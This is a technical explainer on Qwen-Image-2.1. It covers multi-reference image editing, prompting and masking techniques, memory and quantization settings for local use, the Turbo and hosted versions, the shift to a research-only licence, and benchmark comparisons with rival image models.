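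When a model generates an image of glass or smoke from text, there is no correct alpha channel to compare it with. A tester can still count the pixels with an opacity between 0 and 1 and view the image over several backgrounds. If a wine glass has such pixels only in a thin line around its outline, the model has drawn an opaque object with smooth edges, and the background won't show through the bowl.

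## Using and running the model since September 2026

Qwen published three demonstrations of multi-reference editing with version 2.1. In one, the model combined six portraits into a group photograph. In another, it used five inputs for a virtual try-on, which shows how clothes would look on a particular person. In the third, it took furnishings from ten reference images, the maximum, and placed them in one room. Martindale's article on the release opens with a generated living room of this kind.

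The demonstrations are hard in different ways. In a group photograph, the model has to keep six faces distinct, and people notice even small errors in a face they know. In a try-on, it has to reshape the clothes to fit a body while keeping the fabric, the buttons and any printed text. Furniture mostly keeps its shape, but a product photograph doesn't show its size. A table lamp and a sofa may each fill their own picture, so it helps to give their sizes in the instruction.

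The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of references. If the model reproduces each reference acceptably 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all *n* come out right is 0.95ⁿ, which is 77 per cent for five references, 74 per cent for six and 60 per cent for ten. To get all ten right in nine attempts out of ten, the model would need a success rate of about 99 per cent for each. A model that often gets at least one of ten furnishings wrong could therefore still produce a single good demonstration.

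### Giving each image a role

An instruction for a try-on with five inputs could look like this:

```
Create one full-length photograph of the woman in image 1.
Image 1: use her face, hair and build. Ignore her clothes.
Image 2: she wears this olive jacket. Keep the brass buttons
and the chest logo. Ignore the man wearing it.
Image 3: she wears these black trousers.
Image 4: she wears these white trainers.
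Image 5: use this wet street as the background. Ignore the
people in it. Match its evening light.
Do not add other clothes or accessories.
```

Most photographs contain more than the user wants from them. Here a man is wearing the jacket and the street has people in it, so an instruction such as "combine these images" would not specify whose face to use. The pictures also conflict. For example, the jacket may be in bright studio light and the street in dim evening light, and only the instruction can specify which light to use.

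The numbers refer to the order of the files. If a program sorts the files by name before sending them, image 3 may become the trainers, and the instruction will wrongly call them trousers. Giving both the number and a short description, such as "these black trousers", lets the model recover from a wrong number and makes the mistake easier for a person to spot.

When a reference photograph of a jacket shows a man wearing it, an instruction such as "ignore the man" doesn't always work, because the model can still attend to the tokens for his face while generating the new picture. Cropping his head out of the photograph first prevents this. It also helps to set the output size explicitly. In Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen-Image-2.0, the last reference image determined the default aspect ratio, so reordering the images could change the output from portrait to landscape.

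Qwen recommended that users of its first editing model have a language model rewrite their instructions first. Anyone who does this with Qwen-Image-2.1 should check that the rewritten instruction still gives every image the right number and role, because a language model that receives only the text doesn't have the information that image 2, for example, shows a man.

### Marking where an edit goes

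As well as text, Qwen-Image-2.1 accepts coloured circles, painted marks and separate masks to show where to edit, according to *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台* (杨, 2026). These can help when a location is awkward to describe in words, such as one window in a wall of forty.

The user draws coloured circles on the input picture, and the instruction refers to them by colour: "Replace the lamp in the red circle with a vase, and remove the cable in the blue circle." The model has to recognise the circles as marks, make the right change in each, and leave the lines out of the result. Circles are quick to draw, and different colours allow several edits in one request. However, a circle around a lamp also contains some of the wall, so the model has to work out where the lamp ends. The model also has to guess what was under the lines. An 8-pixel-wide line around a circle 400 pixels across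 covers about 10,000 pixels.

The user can follow an object's outline more closely with a brush, but the paint hides even more. This doesn't matter if the model is going to remove or replace the object, but it's a problem if the user wants to turn a grey wool coat blue and keep its weave. Opaque paint covers the weave, and semi-transparent paint leaves it visible but distorts its colour.

A mask is a separate picture the same size as the photograph, usually white where the edit should go and black elsewhere. It leaves the photograph itself untouched, so it is the better choice for the wool coat. It also works better when the boundary has to be exact, or when marks would be easy to miss because the photograph already contains their colour, such as a red circle on a red poster. A shop with 500 product photographs could have a segmentation program draw all the masks.

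Even with a mask, the rest of the picture may change. Qwen does not appear to have published how the mask enters the network, and the VAE alone alters pixels slightly. The user can restore the untouched areas afterwards by combining the edited picture *E* with the original *O*, where *m* is the value of the mask from 0 to 1:

*R* = *mE* + (1 − *m*)*O*

The Pillow library does this in one command:

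```
result = Image.composite(edited, original, mask)
```

Both pictures and the mask must have the same dimensions. Blurring the edge of the mask over about ten pixels avoids a visible seam. For example, if a patch of wall has a brightness of 180 in the original and 184 in the edited version, a mask value of 0.5 gives 182. The mask must also cover any side effects of the edit that should be kept. If a new vase casts a shadow on the table and the mask covers only the vase, combining the pictures removes the shadow.

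### Lost faces, missing references and shifted pixels

Qwen's earlier editors had three recurring faults: they altered faces and products, left out reference images, and moved parts of the picture that should have stayed still. 杨 reports that version 2.1 better preserves faces and the text, texture and shape of products, but lists no improvement for the other two faults. Nobody seems to have measured how often any of these faults occur in version 2.1. The remedies below are based on how these models work, and none has a measured success rate.

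Faces often come out poorly because they take up too little of the reference image. If a face is 600 pixels wide in a photograph of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels, shrinking the whole photograph to 1,248 by 832 leaves the face only 125 pixels wide. If the user first crops the photograph to a 1,200-pixel square around the face and shrinks that to 1,024 pixels, the face is 512 pixels wide. It then covers about 17 times as many tokens, although the cropped reference uses almost the same number of tokens in total as the shrunken full photograph.

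Another remedy is a second pass with a LoRA made for repairing faces. *Qwen-Image-2.1-Studio*, a free web app by the Hugging Face user xyzanonimous5, offers many ready-made LoRAs, including ones for swapping faces and restoring pictures. A user could make a group photograph and then repair one face at a time. A restoration LoRA needs more caution, because it may replace a blurred face with a sharp but invented one.

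The same app accepts only one or two reference images, although the model accepts up to ten. Users can get around this by arranging several garments on one sheet and supplying it as a single reference, but each garment is then shown in less detail. Five garments on a sheet of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels have about 210,000 pixels each, compared with about a million for a garment with its own image.

If the model leaves out a reference, the user should first check that the instruction mentions it. A different random seed may be enough, since the omission can depend on the rough layout formed in the first denoising steps. With many references, it can be safer to add the missing object in a second edit, with the first result and the object as inputs and a mask for the object's position. Using the formula above to combine the new area with the first result prevents the second edit from damaging faces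 that were already right.

Unsloth recommends image sides divisible by 32, and resizing an image to meet this recommendation can shift its pixels. A common video frame measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and its width is divisible by 32 but its height is not. A program that stretches the height to 1,088 moves the bottom edge down by 8 pixels and everything above it by proportionally less. A program that crops the height to 1,056 by cutting 12 rows from the top and 12 from the bottom moves the whole picture up by 12 pixels.

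To avoid both, the user can add 8 rows of pixels at the bottom before editing and cut them off afterwards. Repeating the last row works better than adding black, which the model might treat as part of the scene. If the picture still moves, the model itself has shifted it, as Yin and colleagues saw in Edit-2509. The user then has to align the edited picture with the original before combining them, or the result will have a doubled edge wherever the mask ends.

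### Settings for local use

The two main ways to run the full model on one's own computer are Diffusers and ComfyUI. Diffusers is a Python library that suits programmers who want to process many pictures automatically. ComfyUI is a visual program in which the user connects boxes for the text encoder, the transformer and the VAE. ComfyUI supported the first Qwen-Image within a day of the model's release, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image gets native support in ComfyUI* (2025). Unsloth lists ComfyUI among the programs that can run its compressed files for version 2.1.

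The right settings depend on the program. Unsloth gives one set for Diffusers and its own application on a graphics card, and another for stable-diffusion.cpp, which doesn't need Python. In the table, the number of passes is twice the number of steps when guidance is on.

| Setting | Diffusers | stable-diffusion.cpp |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising steps | 40 | 20 |
| Guidance | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Passes through the transformer | 40 | 40 |
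| Negative prompt | Blank | Blank |
| Sampler | The pipeline's own | Euler |
| Size for a first test | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,024 × 1,024 |

The sampler is the rule that decides how far each prediction moves the latent. The two recipes use different step counts but need about the same amount of computation. Copying the guidance value of 6 into Diffusers would double the waiting time and apply a setting that Qwen's own pipeline does not use. Unsloth therefore advises Diffusers users to set guidance to 1.0 rather than rely on the default.

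Qwen's native sizes range from a square of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels to a widescreen picture of 2,752 by 1,536. All have 4.2 to 4.3 million pixels, so the shape has little effect on the waiting time. Unsloth's application allows at most 2,048 pixels per side, which rules out every native size except the square. The smaller test sizes, such as 1,152 by 864, have about a quarter as many pixels. They are useful for trying out the wording of an instruction, but the model lays out a picture differently at another size, so a user who likes a small version may not get the same picture at full size.

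Using the same random seed makes it easier to compare two instructions. The starting noise is then identical, so most of the difference between the pictures comes from the wording. Unsloth uses 42, but any fixed number works.

### Memory

The uncompressed transformer and text encoder take up about 30 gigabytes, which is too much for most consumer graphics cards. Compressed versions store the weights with fewer bits. Unsloth estimates that Qwen-Image-2.1 runs in about 11 gigabytes of graphics memory with 4-bit weights and 24 gigabytes with 8-bit weights, but says these are not tested minimums.

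| Hardware | Suggested starting point |
|---|---|
| Graphics card with 12–16 GB | 4-bit weights, 1,024 × 1,024 |
| Graphics card with 24 GB | 8-bit weights at 512 × 512, or 4-bit weights at 1,024 × 1,024 |
| No graphics card, 12–16 GB of main memory | 4-bit weights for both the transformer and the text encoder |
| Apple computer with at least 12–16 GB of shared memory | Compressed weights in the GGUF format |

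The first figure, 11 gigabytes, is plausible. The 15 billion parameters take up about 7.5 gigabytes at four bits each. Unsloth stores the most sensitive layers more precisely, and the VAE and the working data also need space.

The second figure is surprisingly large, since the 8-bit transformer takes up only about 7 gigabytes. The rest is probably the text encoder, whose 8 billion parameters need another 16 gigabytes if they stay at two bytes each, for a total of over 23. That would leave almost no working space on a 24-gigabyte card, which fits Unsloth's advice to start with pictures of only 512 by 512 pixels. Removing the encoder from the card after it has read the instruction would free most of this memory, since the denoising steps don't use the encoder.

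Unsloth also describes running 8-bit weights with 6 gigabytes of graphics memory through offloading, in which the program keeps the model in main memory and moves parts of it to the graphics card when it needs them. The transformer alone is larger than 6 gigabytes, so the program must move it in pieces, which slows down the generation of each picture. Using fewer denoising steps saves time but hardly any memory, because the program reuses the same memory at every step.

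Unsloth compared two common 8-bit formats, INT8 and FP8, using LPIPS (lower is better). The average difference was 0.064 for INT8 and 0.112 for FP8, and the largest was 0.167 for INT8 and 0.329 for FP8. The files are nearly the same size, at 7.26 and 7.12 gigabytes, so INT8 is the better default, and Unsloth uses it as its default. The comparison doesn't show how either format affects small lettering, faces from a reference image or the alpha channel.

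#### Memory for reference images

All of Unsloth's estimates are for text-to-image use, the only use its application supported for this model at release. The guide suggested FLUX.2 klein, a model from another developer, for working with reference images. Nobody seems to have published measured memory figures for Qwen-Image-2.1 with several reference images.

The size of the stored keys and values gives a rough estimate of how many references fit in memory. They took between 0.5 and 2.1 gigabytes per reference of 4,096 tokens. With 4-bit weights, a 24-gigabyte card has about 13 gigabytes to spare, which would fit all ten references at the lowest value, about eight at the middle value of 1.6 gigabytes, and six at the highest. A 12-gigabyte card has only about 1 gigabyte to spare, enough for one reference at best. Removing the 4-bit text encoder after use would free another 4 gigabytes, enough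 for two to nine references.

These numbers leave out the temporary memory needed for the first denoising step, when the transformer processes all the references, so the practical limits may be lower. It is safer to measure memory use in Diffusers by running the same request with one reference and then with two, and reading the peak each time with the PyTorch function `torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated()`. If the peak rises from 14 to 15.6 gigabytes, each extra reference takes about 1.6 gigabytes, and ten references would need roughly 28. Users can run this test before buying a card or starting a long job to find out whether they need to shrink the references.

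### Turbo and the hosted versions

On 9 October 2026, gen-ai.news reported that the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, which takes 8 denoising steps instead of 40, could be downloaded. Two days later, 杨 reported that Alibaba's Qianwen AI platform offered hosted versions called Pro and Turbo.

Turbo reduces the number of token passes by a factor of about five for a text-only request, but by only about 2.8 for a request with ten references of 4,096 tokens each. With that many references, a large part of the work is the single pass that reads them, which takes the same time in either version. The text encoder and the VAE also take as long as before, so the overall speedup is smaller than the reduction in token passes.

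Turbo's images may be somewhat lower in quality, because with fewer steps the model has fewer chances to correct an early mistake, such as giving two people in a group photograph the same face. According to gen-ai.news, the open question for users is how Turbo compares with the 40-step version across varied prompts and edits. Users can reasonably test the wording of a prompt with Turbo and produce the final picture with the full model. However, the same seed won't give the same picture in both, so the composition still has to be worked out in the full model.

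Other users soon compressed the Turbo weights. *Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized*, by abenzerps, contains ComfyUI files in several formats, including NVFP4, a 4-bit format for recent Nvidia cards. It also contains files for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. It has about 5,660 likes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared with 496 for Qwen's own Turbo page. Likes are a crude measure of use, but the gap suggests that many people want a version that fits on an ordinary computer.

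The hosted versions avoid the memory problem because they run on Alibaba's computers. A developer sends the instruction and images and gets a picture back. 杨 describes uses in design, online shops and marketing. The announcement, as 杨 reports it, did not include prices or explain how Pro differs from the downloadable 40-step model. It gave the limit of ten reference images for Qwen-Image-2.1 in general, but did not confirm that limit for Pro or Turbo.

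The table shows what Alibaba and press reports have confirmed about the two capabilities in each version.

| Version | Access | Reference images | Transparent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Weights | Up to ten | Generation and editing |
| Turbo | Weights | Editing confirmed; ten likely, as the architecture is the same | Generation in Qwen's showcase; editing unconfirmed |
| Turbo | Hosted | Editing confirmed; limit unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
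| Pro | Hosted | Editing confirmed; limit unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Turbo keeps the same architecture, so it can accept the same inputs, but distillation can still weaken an ability that was rare in the training examples. If Turbo's examples included few requests with eight or more references, or few for glass and smoke on a transparent background, it could be noticeably worse at these tasks. A hosted service may also convert every result to JPEG, which removes the alpha channel. A developer can test whether a hosted version supports transparency with one request, by asking for a solid object on a transparent background and reading the alpha values.

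### The licence

Qwen-Image-2.1 is free for anyone to download and use for research, but commercial use requires a separate licence from Qwen, gen-ai.news reported at the release. The first Qwen-Image came with the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute a model commercially if they keep the licence text and notices.

The change also applies to the compressed versions by Unsloth and abenzerps and to Qwen's own Turbo version, which all carry the same research licence, so a shop can't avoid the restriction by downloading one of those instead. A shop might use the new capabilities to make a transparent cut-out of a jacket it sells, or to show ten of its furnishings together in a room. These are typical uses, but the shop needs permission before it can publish the results as advertisements.

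Some observers pointed out that Qwen had replaced the Apache licence, according to *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*. The change matters most to developers with paid products built on the earlier Qwen models, because they must negotiate with Alibaba before moving those products to version 2.1. They also can't tell in advance what a licence will cost. Qwen does not appear to have publicly explained the change.

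Alibaba may have chosen the research licence to protect its hosted service. Under Apache 2.0, any cloud company could have sold access to Qwen-Image-2.1 in competition with Alibaba. Under the research licence, a business that wants the model must either negotiate a licence for the weights with Alibaba or pay for Alibaba's hosted versions. The release still gave researchers and hobbyists more than versions 2.0 and 3.0 did, since Alibaba kept the weights of those models closed.

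#### Whether the model is open source

TechNode wrote in its headline that Qwen "open-sources" the model, while gen-ai.news and Martindale called it "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition requires a licence to allow use in any field, including business. A licence that reserves commercial use therefore does not qualify as open source, even if anyone can download the files.

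People who use "open source" loosely usually mean that they can download a model, run it offline and adapt it. Qwen-Image-2.1 allows this, so the difference from the strict meaning may hardly matter to a researcher. For a business, a headline saying that Alibaba "open-sources" the model is misleading because it implies the same freedom as with the first Qwen-Image. "Open-weight" is more accurate because it describes what Alibaba published without implying any particular rights.

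A business that doesn't want to negotiate can still use the older models, since releasing a new version under a different licence doesn't withdraw the old one. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 and Qwen-Image-Layered are both under the Apache 2.0 licence, and a shop can use one after the other to make a cut-out from several photographs. The shop would lose the ability to use up to ten reference images and would have to run two large transformers instead of one small one.

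## Rival models on reference images, as of December 2026

Accepting ten reference images is no longer unusual. Google's newest image model accepts up to 14, and a model that Alibaba's Wan team released five months before Qwen-Image-2.1 accepts nine. Reproducing ten references faithfully is much harder. In a March 2026 test, Qwen's previous open editor scored 8.3 out of 10 with one to three references but only 0.7 with eight to ten. The best closed model scored 8.2 with eight to ten. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on Qwen-Image-2.1.

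### Input limits

Google introduced Nano Banana 3 on 8 December 2026. Alessio and Segaran (2026) call it the company's most precise image model in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*. In Flow, Google's creative tool, the model accepts up to 14 reference images to keep characters, products and styles consistent (Google, 2026). Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing* that all Gemini users aged 18 and over can use the model, within limits that depend on their subscription.

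The Wan team's *Wan-Image* (2026) reports that Wan2.7-Image accepts up to nine input images. The Wan and Qwen teams are both part of Alibaba, which therefore has two competing image models with nearly the same limit.

| Developer | Model | Released | Reference images | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 3 | December 2026 | Up to 14 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | Up to 10 | Yes |
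| Alibaba (Wan) | Wan2.7-Image | April 2026 | Up to 9 | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2 | April 2026 | Several; limit unconfirmed | No |
| ByteDance | Seedream 5.0 Lite | By April 2026 | Several; limit unconfirmed | No |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.2 | November 2025 | Several; limit unconfirmed | Yes |

Closed models could already take ten reference images before Qwen-Image-2.1 came out. *MACRO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, both from late 2025, with up to ten. Among downloadable models, OmniGen2 accepts at most five, and BAGEL has no fixed limit but gets much worse beyond three. Qwen-Image-2.1's limit is a bigger advance over Qwen's own open editors than over its closed rivals.

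### The claim about Nano Banana 2.0

Qwen claims that Qwen-Image-2.1 beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0 on internal benchmarks, according to Martindale. gen-ai.news describes a broader claim, that the model matches or surpasses several closed models on standard image-generation benchmarks. Google released Nano Banana 2.0, also written Nano Banana 2, in February 2026 and has since released versions 2.1 and 3, so Qwen's model may not beat Google's current one even if the claim is right.

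Qwen's best-documented benchmark for image generation is Qwen-Image-Bench. Li, Hu and colleagues at Alibaba developed it with professional artists and published it in May 2026. It contains 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in Chinese and English. None of the prompts comes with a reference image, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model can combine a face from one photograph with a jacket from another.

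The benchmark covers image quality, aesthetics, agreement with the prompt, fidelity to the real world, and creative generation. Li and colleagues divide these five areas into 56 narrower criteria, such as correct anatomy and accurate lettering. A program called Q-Judger scores every picture on all 56, and the benchmark averages the scores level by level into an overall result. The team built Q-Judger from Alibaba's own language model Qwen3.6-27B and trained it on ratings by 80 art specialists, who did not know which model had made each picture. Q-Judger's rankings correlated at 0.92 with those of human experts.

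*Beyond Basic Generation*, a summary by Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, ranks GPT-Image-2 first among the 18 models tested, with 64.7 points in Chinese and 65.2 in English. Nano Banana 2.0, GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro followed roughly five points behind, less than one point apart. Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro was fifth.

Those three models scored so close together that a new model could move from fifth place to second by scoring slightly above 60. Beating Nano Banana 2.0 would then be almost the same as beating most closed models. A version of Qwen-Image-2.0 with extra reinforcement learning scored 57.84, so a further gain of two or three points by September is plausible, though GPT-Image-2 would still be well ahead.

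Alibaba built the prompts, the judge (Q-Judger) and one of the competitors, which is a reason for caution. It also recommends using the judge's scores to improve image models. Qwen has not said whether it used them to train version 2.1. If it did, the model may have learned to produce images that Q-Judger scores highly, and its score would overstate the quality people see. However, the May ranking put a rival first by a clear margin, and outsiders can repeat the test because Alibaba published both the judge and the prompts.

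Preference arenas rate generation and editing separately. The extra reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Image-2.0's rating by 78 points for generation, to 1,193, and by 93 for editing, to 1,349. On the usual chess-style scale, a lead of Δ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

The improved version should therefore beat the original in about 61 per cent of votes on generation and 63 per cent on editing. Each total depends on the other models in that arena, so the higher total for editing (1,349, against 1,193 for generation) doesn't mean that the model edits better than it generates. Qwen-Image-2.1 does not appear to have a published rank in an independent arena for either task.

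### From one reference to ten

Chen and colleagues built MacroBench, the benchmark closest to Qwen-Image-2.1's advertised capabilities. It has 4,000 requests, each with one to ten input images, split equally among four tasks. In customization, the model combines people, objects, clothes, scenes and styles from separate pictures. The other tasks are illustrating a text, drawing a scene from a new viewpoint, and predicting the next image in a video sequence. Each task has 250 requests in each of four groups: one to three images, four or five, six or seven, and eight to ten.

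Google's Gemini 3 Flash judges the results. For customization, it gives every reference a consistency score *c*ᵢ and gives the whole picture a score *P* for following the instruction. The benchmark combines them as

*C* = *n* / (1/*c*₁ + 1/*c*₂ + … + 1/*c*ₙ),  *S* = √(*C* × *P*)

*C* is the harmonic mean, which low values pull down strongly. If nine references score 9 and the tenth scores 1, the ordinary average is 8.2, but the harmonic mean is 5. So a picture that leaves out one of ten people can't get a high score just because the other nine look right.

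The table shows the customization scores. "Retrained" means that Chen and colleagues trained the model further on their own data.

| Model | 1–3 images | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 9.67 | 9.57 | 9.30 | 8.23 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.58 | 9.24 | 8.18 | 7.01 |
| BAGEL | 6.78 | 3.96 | 2.87 | 2.19 |
| BAGEL, retrained | 9.00 | 8.84 | 8.01 | 6.23 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 8.27 | 4.55 | 1.15 | 0.69 |
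| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, retrained | 8.77 | 7.85 | 5.89 | 3.49 |

All six scores fall as the number of references rises, but some of this comes from the formula. Suppose a model gets each reference right 90 per cent of the time, scoring 9, and otherwise scores 1. The average of *C* is 8.2 with one reference but about 5.9 with ten, although the model is just as reliable on each one. This effect may account for part of the decline in the closed models' scores, but it is far too small to explain Edit-2511's score of 0.69.

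In the test, the open models also received smaller reference images as the number of images grew. Each image was 1,024 pixels on a side for one or two images, 768 for three to five, and 512 for six to ten, while the closed models used their default settings. An image in a ten-image request therefore had a quarter of the pixels of an image supplied alone. The retrained models did much better with the same small images, so lost resolution can't be the main reason Edit-2511's performance declined so sharply.

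Training seems to matter more. Chen and colleagues used 400,000 examples with an average of 5.4 input images, whereas earlier datasets rarely had more than three to five per example. On requests with eight to ten images, the new data raised Edit-2511's score fivefold and nearly tripled BAGEL's. Giving more weight to examples with many references improved results on such requests without harming results on simpler ones. The retrained models had an advantage because the training and test requests, although they did not overlap, came from the same production process. Even so, the result supports Wei and colleagues' earlier evidence that training, more than architecture, held back Qwen's older editors. Version 2.1's performance with ten references probably depends on how many such examples Qwen trained it on, which Qwen has not disclosed.

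Gemini 3 Flash is a reasonable judge, though its headline correlation with human scores, 0.82 over 280 images, overstates its reliability. 120 of those were real target images, to which the researchers automatically assigned a human score of 10. For the 160 images that people rated, the correlation was 0.77. GPT-4.1, a judge in some earlier benchmarks, had a correlation of only 0.45.

In another experiment, the researchers put all the reference images on a single sheet, as users of an app with a low input limit might do. The retrained BAGEL's average score fell from 8.02 to 5.60, with a drop even for one to three images. Supplying the images separately is therefore worthwhile when the software allows it.

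In the other experiment, the program kept only the 30 per cent of each reference's tokens that appeared most relevant. The average score rose slightly, to 8.11. If the same reduction worked for Qwen-Image-2.1, a 16-gigabyte cache for ten references would shrink to about 5 gigabytes. Nobody seems to have tried this with Qwen's model.

### Newer closed models with fewer references

MacroBench is too old to include GPT-Image-2. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-Image-2 and ten other models in October, but not Qwen-Image-2.1. Most of the benchmark's 2,390 requests use two to four references. The tasks are combining objects or people, transferring an attribute such as a hairstyle, taking several elements from one picture, editing graphics with text and logos, and working out an unstated change from examples.

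Gemini 3 Pro writes a list of yes-or-no questions for each request, then answers them for the finished picture. The questions cover following the instruction (20 per cent of the overall score), consistency with the references (25 per cent), composition (25 per cent), avoiding unrequested changes (20 per cent) and visual quality (10 per cent).

| Model | Overall | Consistency with references | Avoiding unrequested changes |
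|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 88.8 | 87.4 | 84.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 85.1 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 72.1 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 78.8 | 74.0 | 71.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 77.5 | 72.1 | 56.8 |
| FLUX.2 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 49.9 | 46.4 | 49.1 |

GPT-Image-1.5 beat Nano Banana Pro on MacroBench but scored 7.6 points lower here. About 60 per cent of that gap comes from unrequested changes, which MacroBench does not score separately. A user who wants a new scene made from several pictures may not mind such changes, but they are a bigger problem for a shop that wants only a different jacket on the same person.

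Nano Banana 2.0 was 31 points ahead of Qwen-Image-Edit on tasks with several reference images. Version 2.1 may have closed that gap, but Qwen's claim about Nano Banana 2.0 is based on a text-to-image benchmark, which doesn't measure performance on those tasks.

The gap also depends on the task. Qwen-Image-Edit scored 66.9 on combining people and objects, against 82.5 for Nano Banana 2, and 39.2 on editing graphics with text and logos, against 79.8. Qwen's published demonstrations of version 2.1, which use portraits, clothes and furniture, mostly show the first kind of task, where its older editor was already closer to Nano Banana 2.

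The ten models in this part of the analysis scored an average of 10.6 points lower on transferring attributes with four reference images than with two, and 12.2 points lower on composition. The requests in the two groups were different, so some of the four-image requests may have been harder for other reasons.

People agreed with 85 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's answers in a check of 5,924 decisions. The choice of test images is a more serious weakness. In 48 per cent of the requests, at least one reference came from Nano Banana Pro or GPT-Image-1.5, and a model may reproduce pictures in its own style more easily. This can't explain GPT-Image-2's lead over Nano Banana Pro. *From Evaluation to Evolution* also puts GPT-Image-2 ahead in all six of its multi-image editing categories, with leads of 0.09 points for portraits and 0.35 for text.

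### Good pictures that ignore their references

*MultiBanana* (2025), a benchmark with 3,769 requests and up to eight references, found that every model it tested did worse as references were added. For the open model DreamOmni2, the scores for following the instruction and matching the references fell almost to the minimum of 1, but the scores for realism and visual quality stayed high, so a person who sees only the finished picture could easily think the model had done what was asked.

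*VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that combine reference images with drawn instructions, such as boxes for the layout or arrows for the direction of light. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 scored the results. The closed models, including Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, did better overall than the open ones, including Edit-2511. Qwen-Image-2.1 was not tested.

Models that followed the drawings more closely also tended to leave more of the boxes and arrows in the finished picture. Qwen-Image-2.1's coloured circles may also be left in the picture, so users may want to check for them. Models that understood the drawings often did better with a drawing than with a written description. Among written descriptions, moderately detailed ones worked better than exhaustive ones.

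The benchmark goes up to seven references, but few of its tasks test long requests. Of its 1,241 tasks, 32 have six references and five have seven, which together make up 3 per cent. In MICo-Bench, another test of combining images, 89.2 per cent of cases have at most five references, according to *RefRoute* (2026), a paper on handling many references more efficiently. An average over either benchmark therefore mostly reflects short requests, and a model could fail every request with seven references without losing much of its score.

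### Wan-Image and Swift-Image

The Wan team ran its own human evaluation of Wan2.7-Image. In its comparisons for text-to-image generation and general editing, it calculated a score as

(wins + 0.5 × cases where both pictures were good) / all comparisons

Comparisons in which both pictures are bad add nothing to either model's score, so two equally good models can both score below 0.5. For example, each model scores 0.4 if each wins 30 per cent of the comparisons, both pictures are good in 20 per cent, and both are bad in the remaining 20 per cent.

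The team reports that Wan2.7-Image surpassed Seedream 5.0 Lite and GPT-Image-1.5 overall but trailed Nano Banana Pro. An outside test, *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), gave similar results for tasks with several images. Its requests include combining pictures, trying on clothes, and editing one picture using details from others. A multimodal language model scored the results, and the table shows its scores for English instructions (higher is better).

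| Model | Following the instruction | Preserving other content | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 4.50 | 4.37 | 3.41 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 4.43 | 4.29 | 3.44 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 4.34 | 4.13 | 3.42 |
| Wan2.7-Image | 4.25 | 4.23 | 3.41 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 3.27 | 3.55 | 2.92 |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 3.16 | 4.13 | 3.14 |

Wan2.7-Image performed nearly as well as Google's models and much better than Qwen's open editor. Alibaba thus had a strong model for several reference images, though not one people could download, months before Qwen-Image-2.1. FLUX.2 Dev matched Seedream 4.5 at preserving content that wasn't meant to change but followed instructions much less closely, which can happen when a model changes too little.

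Swift-Image, from August 2026, resembles Qwen-Image-2.1 more closely. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a 6-billion-parameter transformer that generates images and edits one or several. It uses the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL encoder as Qwen-Image-2.1. Like Qwen-Image-2.0, it leaves the encoder's image tokens out of the transformer's sequence, because the team found that these tokens lengthened the sequence without measurably improving quality.

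Like Qwen's first editor, Swift-Image uses a separate position coordinate to distinguish images. It places consecutive input images 10 units apart on that coordinate. According to Hu and colleagues, this spacing reduces copy-and-paste errors, in which part of a reference appears in the result without fitting the new scene.

In their own tests, they report the best overall editing results among the open models compared, and almost no loss in a 3-billion-parameter version. Their overall score averages three public editing benchmarks with their own, so it mixes single-image and multi-image editing. The tests also predate Qwen-Image-2.1. The results do make it more believable that a 7-billion-parameter transformer can compete with much larger open models, since another team reached a similar result with a slightly smaller one.

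### Counting the references a model keeps

Suppose one model accepts 14 reference images and reproduces 55 per cent of them correctly, while another accepts ten and reproduces 80 per cent. Given the maximum number of images, the first would reproduce 7.7 correctly on average and the second 8. The second would be more useful despite its lower limit, and its users would have fewer images to prepare.

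A tester could measure this by checking each reference separately and reporting, for each length of request, the average share of references the model kept and the share of pictures in which it kept all of them. The average suits a mood board, where one wrong lamp hardly matters, while the share of pictures with every reference intact suits a group portrait. MacroBench already scores each reference, but its published result combines those scores with one for following the instruction, so readers can't recover either number from it.

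The criteria have to match what each reference is for. *Scaling Multi-Reference Image Generation with Dynamic Reward Optimization* (2026) criticises benchmarks that lack separate criteria for different types of reference. For example, a picture supplied for its pose should determine the position of the arms, while a portrait should determine only the face. Asking only how similar the output is to each reference would penalise a model for correctly ignoring the face in the pose picture.

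The tester also has to change only the number of references. One way is to start with a request for two objects and add others to the same scene until there are ten. If the first two objects become less accurate as others are added, the extra references are the likely cause. Every reference should keep the same resolution. For Qwen-Image-2.1, the tester should also shuffle the references, because their order can affect the result.

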